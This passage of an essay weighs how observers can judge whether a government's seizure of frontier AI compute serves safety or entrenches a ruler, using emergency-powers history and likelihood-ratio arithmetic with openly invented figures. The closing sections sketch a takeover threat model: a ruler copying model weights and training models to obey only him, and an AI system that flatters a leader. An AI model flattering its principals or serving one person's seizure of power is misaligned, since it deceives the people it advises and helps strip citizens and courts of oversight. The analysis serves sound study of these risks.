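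Most of the long-running emergencies allow sanctions on foreign governments, companies or individuals, and they have not kept any president in office. A power's long duration is therefore weak evidence of why a president first wanted it. The renewal figures are more useful as a warning to designers that an end date often fails to end a power when its holder can postpone that date without anyone else's approval.

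Requiring a legislative vote is better but also has a mixed record, as the Defense Production Act shows. Israel's parliament can renew the state of emergency every year, and *Permanent Emergency*, a comparison of emergency constitutions, argues that renewal has become routine.

An end date can also fail because legislators keep extending it or make the powers permanent, as Congress has done with surveillance law. The Patriot Act, passed six weeks after the attacks of September 2001, set 16 of its provisions to expire at the end of 2005. After two short extensions, Congress made 14 of them permanent in March 2006. It extended the other two, on roving wiretaps and business records, several more times before letting them lapse in March 2020, though the government could still use them in investigations that had already begun. Congress has also renewed Section 702, a 2008 power to collect foreigners'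 communications from American companies, in 2012, 2018 and 2024.

The votes did sometimes change the law. When Congress renewed the business-records power in 2015, it ended the bulk collection of Americans' phone records. An end date may therefore be most valuable as a time when the government has to explain itself and opponents can bargain for limits.

### Combining the tests

An observer who has results from several tests can combine them using likelihood ratios. For a given test result, the likelihood ratio is the share of entrenching takeovers that would produce it divided by the share of safety-motivated takeovers that would. The observer multiplies the odds of entrenchment by this number:

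new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The figures below are invented, because nobody has collected real ones.

| Out of 100 takeovers of each kind | Entrenching | Safety-motivated |
|---|---|---|
| Target only opponents | 60 | 10 |
| Have no end date | 80 | 50 |
| Do both | 54 | 8 |

Suppose the observer starts with a 20 per cent chance that a takeover is meant to entrench the ruler, or odds of 1 to 4. The order targets only opponents, which is six times as likely under entrenchment as under a safety motive (60/10), so the odds become 6 to 4 and the chance rises to 60 per cent. The order also has no end date, which is 1.6 times as likely under entrenchment (80/50), so the odds become 9.6 to 4 and the chance rises to about 71 per cent.

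But that second multiplication is valid only if the two results are independent among takeovers of the same kind, and they probably aren't. A government that rushes out an order against particular people may leave out the end date because of the rush, whatever its motive. In the table, 54 of the 60 entrenching takeovers that target only opponents also lack an end date, and so do 8 of the 10 safety-motivated ones. The ratio for both results together is therefore 54/8, or 6.75, not 9.6. The odds become 6.75 to 4, a probability of about 63 per cent. Once the observer knows who the targets are, the missing end date adds only about three percentage points.

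This error can be large when an observer uses all five tests. Suppose a takeover fails all five and each failure has a ratio of 2. If the failures were independent, the combined ratio would be 32, and the chance of entrenchment would rise from 20 to 89 per cent. If all five followed from a single decision to act by secret decree, the combined ratio would be only 2, and the chance would rise to 33 per cent. The observer should ask how surprising each new failure is given the ones already known.

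The result also depends heavily on the starting figure. If the chance of entrenchment starts at 5 per cent, learning that the order targets only opponents would raise it to 24 per cent, not 60. A country's recent history is a sensible guide to that figure. In April 2020 V-Dem rated the risk that pandemic measures would damage democracy by how badly each government had violated standards for emergencies and whether its democracy was already in decline. An observer who uses a ruler's record to choose the starting figure shouldn't count it again as a failed test.

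Two reasonable people could easily disagree about whether the first ratio should be 6, which makes the chance 60 per cent, or 3, which makes it 43 per cent. They can use the arithmetic to find which of their assumptions they disagree about, but not to settle the disagreement.

### Rulers who pass the tests on paper

In the invented table, 20 of the 100 entrenching takeovers have an end date, compared with 50 of the 100 safety-motivated ones. Seeing an end date would therefore lower the estimated chance of entrenchment from 20 to 9 per cent. Suppose that rulers seeking entrenchment learn that observers look for end dates, and 30 more of them add one. Half of each kind of takeover would then have an end date, so the test could not help tell them apart. Publishing a list of tests makes it more likely that rulers will adapt to them in this way.

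Written rules have some effect. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) examined 853 emergency declarations and classed 115, about 13 per cent, as unlawful because the government declared the emergency improperly, broke the rules while it lasted or prolonged it past the constitutional limit. Governments usually kept to their constitutions, but the study measures only legality, and a lawful emergency can still help a ruler stay in power.

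More elaborate rules did not always produce more lawful behaviour. Among 97 emergencies declared in response to domestic events, unlawful ones were more common in countries with two legislative chambers and in countries whose constitutions allowed more grounds for declaring an emergency. Perhaps a leader who needs the consent of two chambers is more tempted to go around them.

A ruler's response to an inconvenient safeguard is harder to fake than the safeguard's text. A court's independence is much more credible after it has ruled against the government and the government has obeyed. An inspector who has published an embarrassing finding and kept the job is better evidence than an inspector's legal mandate. The same goes for an opposition party that has kept its access to a national cluster through a bitter dispute with the president. A ruler could stage a small defeat, but allowing real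 ones would start to undermine the purpose of the takeover.

However, this evidence takes time to appear. A new project has no record, so an observer has to rely on safeguards that require the ruler to give something up immediately, such as giving other parties physical control over part of the hardware.

### Honest governments that act in haste

The Covid-19 pandemic, which produced many emergencies at once, provides some of the best evidence that well-meaning governments break rules too. In *Covid and the Constitution*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026) found that unlawful emergencies during the pandemic were substantially more likely in democracies, and that the risk of unlawful behaviour was higher where the rule of law was better. In the earlier study of 853 declarations, by contrast, autocratic governments were more likely to break their constitutions.

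Haste is a more plausible explanation for the violations than a desire for dictatorship, which is unlikely to have been strongest among leaders of the countries with the best courts. Many governments had to shut schools and borders within days under laws not written for a pandemic. But the pandemic also gave leaders a popular reason to avoid their parliaments, and some may have taken advantage of it. The finding doesn't show that the violations were harmless.

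Haste also makes the lack of a hearing on the first day weak evidence. Suppose 70 per cent of entrenchers and 50 per cent of guardians would skip the hearing, a ratio of 1.4. Two months later, perhaps 60 per cent of entrenchers but only 10 per cent of guardians would still refuse one, a ratio of 6. These figures are also invented, but the rise in the ratio is realistic, because urgency becomes a weaker excuse over time while an entrencher's reasons for avoiding a judge remain.

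Frequent emergencies make this harder to judge. Lawfare calculated in April 2026 that President Trump was on pace to issue six and a half times as many emergency orders as in an average presidential term this century, excluding those based on the main sanctions law. When a government treats so many matters as urgent, a rushed order reveals less about any one of them. It is also less believable that officials had no time to prepare a proper procedure.

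### A worse successor

A guardian could build a project that passes all five tests and then lose an election to an entrencher. The test results would have been correct about the guardian's motives, but the entrencher would still take over the clusters, staff and weights. If each new president independently had a 10 per cent chance of being an entrencher, the chance of at least one entrencher among the next five would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. A permanent project therefore needs safeguards against future presidents.

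The national emergency at the US southern border shows how easily a president can reverse a predecessor's decision, including a decision to give up emergency powers. President Trump declared the emergency in February 2019, President Biden ended it on his first day in office, and Trump reinstated it on his first day back in January 2025.

Oversight by rivals is weaker than it looks, because the rivals may hope to inherit the project. Lührmann and Rooney point out in Good Authority that new leaders who defeat an aspiring autocrat have less reason to restore the old limits while trying to establish their own control. Similarly, an opposition party that expects to win the next election might object to how the president uses a national cluster but not try very hard to limit the president's powers over it.

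A statute would restrain a successor better than an executive order would, unless the successor's party controlled Congress and repealed it. Congress could also make the project's powers lapse a few months after each inauguration unless both houses voted to renew them with some support from the minority party. But a stubborn minority could then shut down a project that was protecting the country from a real danger.

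### What an observer can judge on the first day

If the government publishes the order, an observer should be able to tell on the first day whom it names, whether it has an end date, whether owners can get a hearing and compensation, and who appoints the inspectors. The text won't show whether officials will quietly exempt the ruler's friends or whether inspectors will see anything important. Access for critics and universities takes the longest to judge, because officials can delay an application for months without formally refusing it.

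*Institutional Order in Episodes of Autocratization*, a V-Dem working paper, covers 69 episodes of autocratization between 1900 and 2021 and compares 31 indicators in pairs to find the order in which they fell. Checks by other branches of government, such as courts and legislatures, tended to weaken first, followed by checks by the media and civil society, and then elections. This suggests that observers should pay most attention early on to how the government treats judges and legislators, and shouldn't be too reassured by elections that still look normal.

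However, democracy declined in all 69 episodes. They show what entrenchment tends to look like at the start but not how often a government weakens a court or a committee and then goes no further, and calculating a likelihood ratio would require both.

### Whether a court or an election would come too late

Waiting for better evidence is reasonable only if someone will still be able to act on it when it arrives. When the Supreme Court ruled against Truman's seizure of the steel mills, nothing he had done in the previous 55 days made the ruling harder to enforce. A ruler who held most of a country's frontier compute for 55 days could copy model weights, train new models to obey only him and start replacing officials who might refuse his orders. A court could then order him to return the chips, but people would have to enforce that order, and he might no longer depend on them.

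Suppose that in each month after a takeover there is a fixed chance, *h*, that the ruler becomes strong enough to ignore courts and voters. The chance that a remedy still works after *n* months is

(1 − *h*)ⁿ.

If *h* is 2 per cent, a court order after two months would still work 96 per cent of the time, and an election after two years 62 per cent of the time. If AI raised *h* to 10 per cent, the court order would still work 81 per cent of the time, but the election only 8 per cent. These numbers are also invented, but they illustrate how a faster technology would weaken slow remedies far more than quick ones.

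*h* is probably still low in an established democracy. Clusters need electricity, cooling and maintenance, and the people who provide these can refuse to work. Police officers and soldiers are still human, and AI systems do not yet control the courts or count the votes. A ruler would probably need years to change this, and many people would notice. But the estimate depends on how quickly AI takes over government work, and a single authority over frontier compute would have more influence over that pace than anyone else.

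AI could also make rulers harder to remove by improving their decisions. *Democracy in Trouble* (Williamson, Akor and Edgell, 2024) found that where democracies survived, anti-democratic leaders had made critical errors and eventually lost their positions as a result. A leader with better forecasts and advice than the opposition might avoid some of those errors. But a leader who trusted an AI system that flattered him might make more errors.

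If later remedies are less reliable, an observer should give more weight to safeguards that work immediately, so a hearing within a week should count for more than generous compensation after five years. A rule could also bar officials from copying the weights until a judge has heard the case, which would preserve the court's choice of remedies without reducing safety much.
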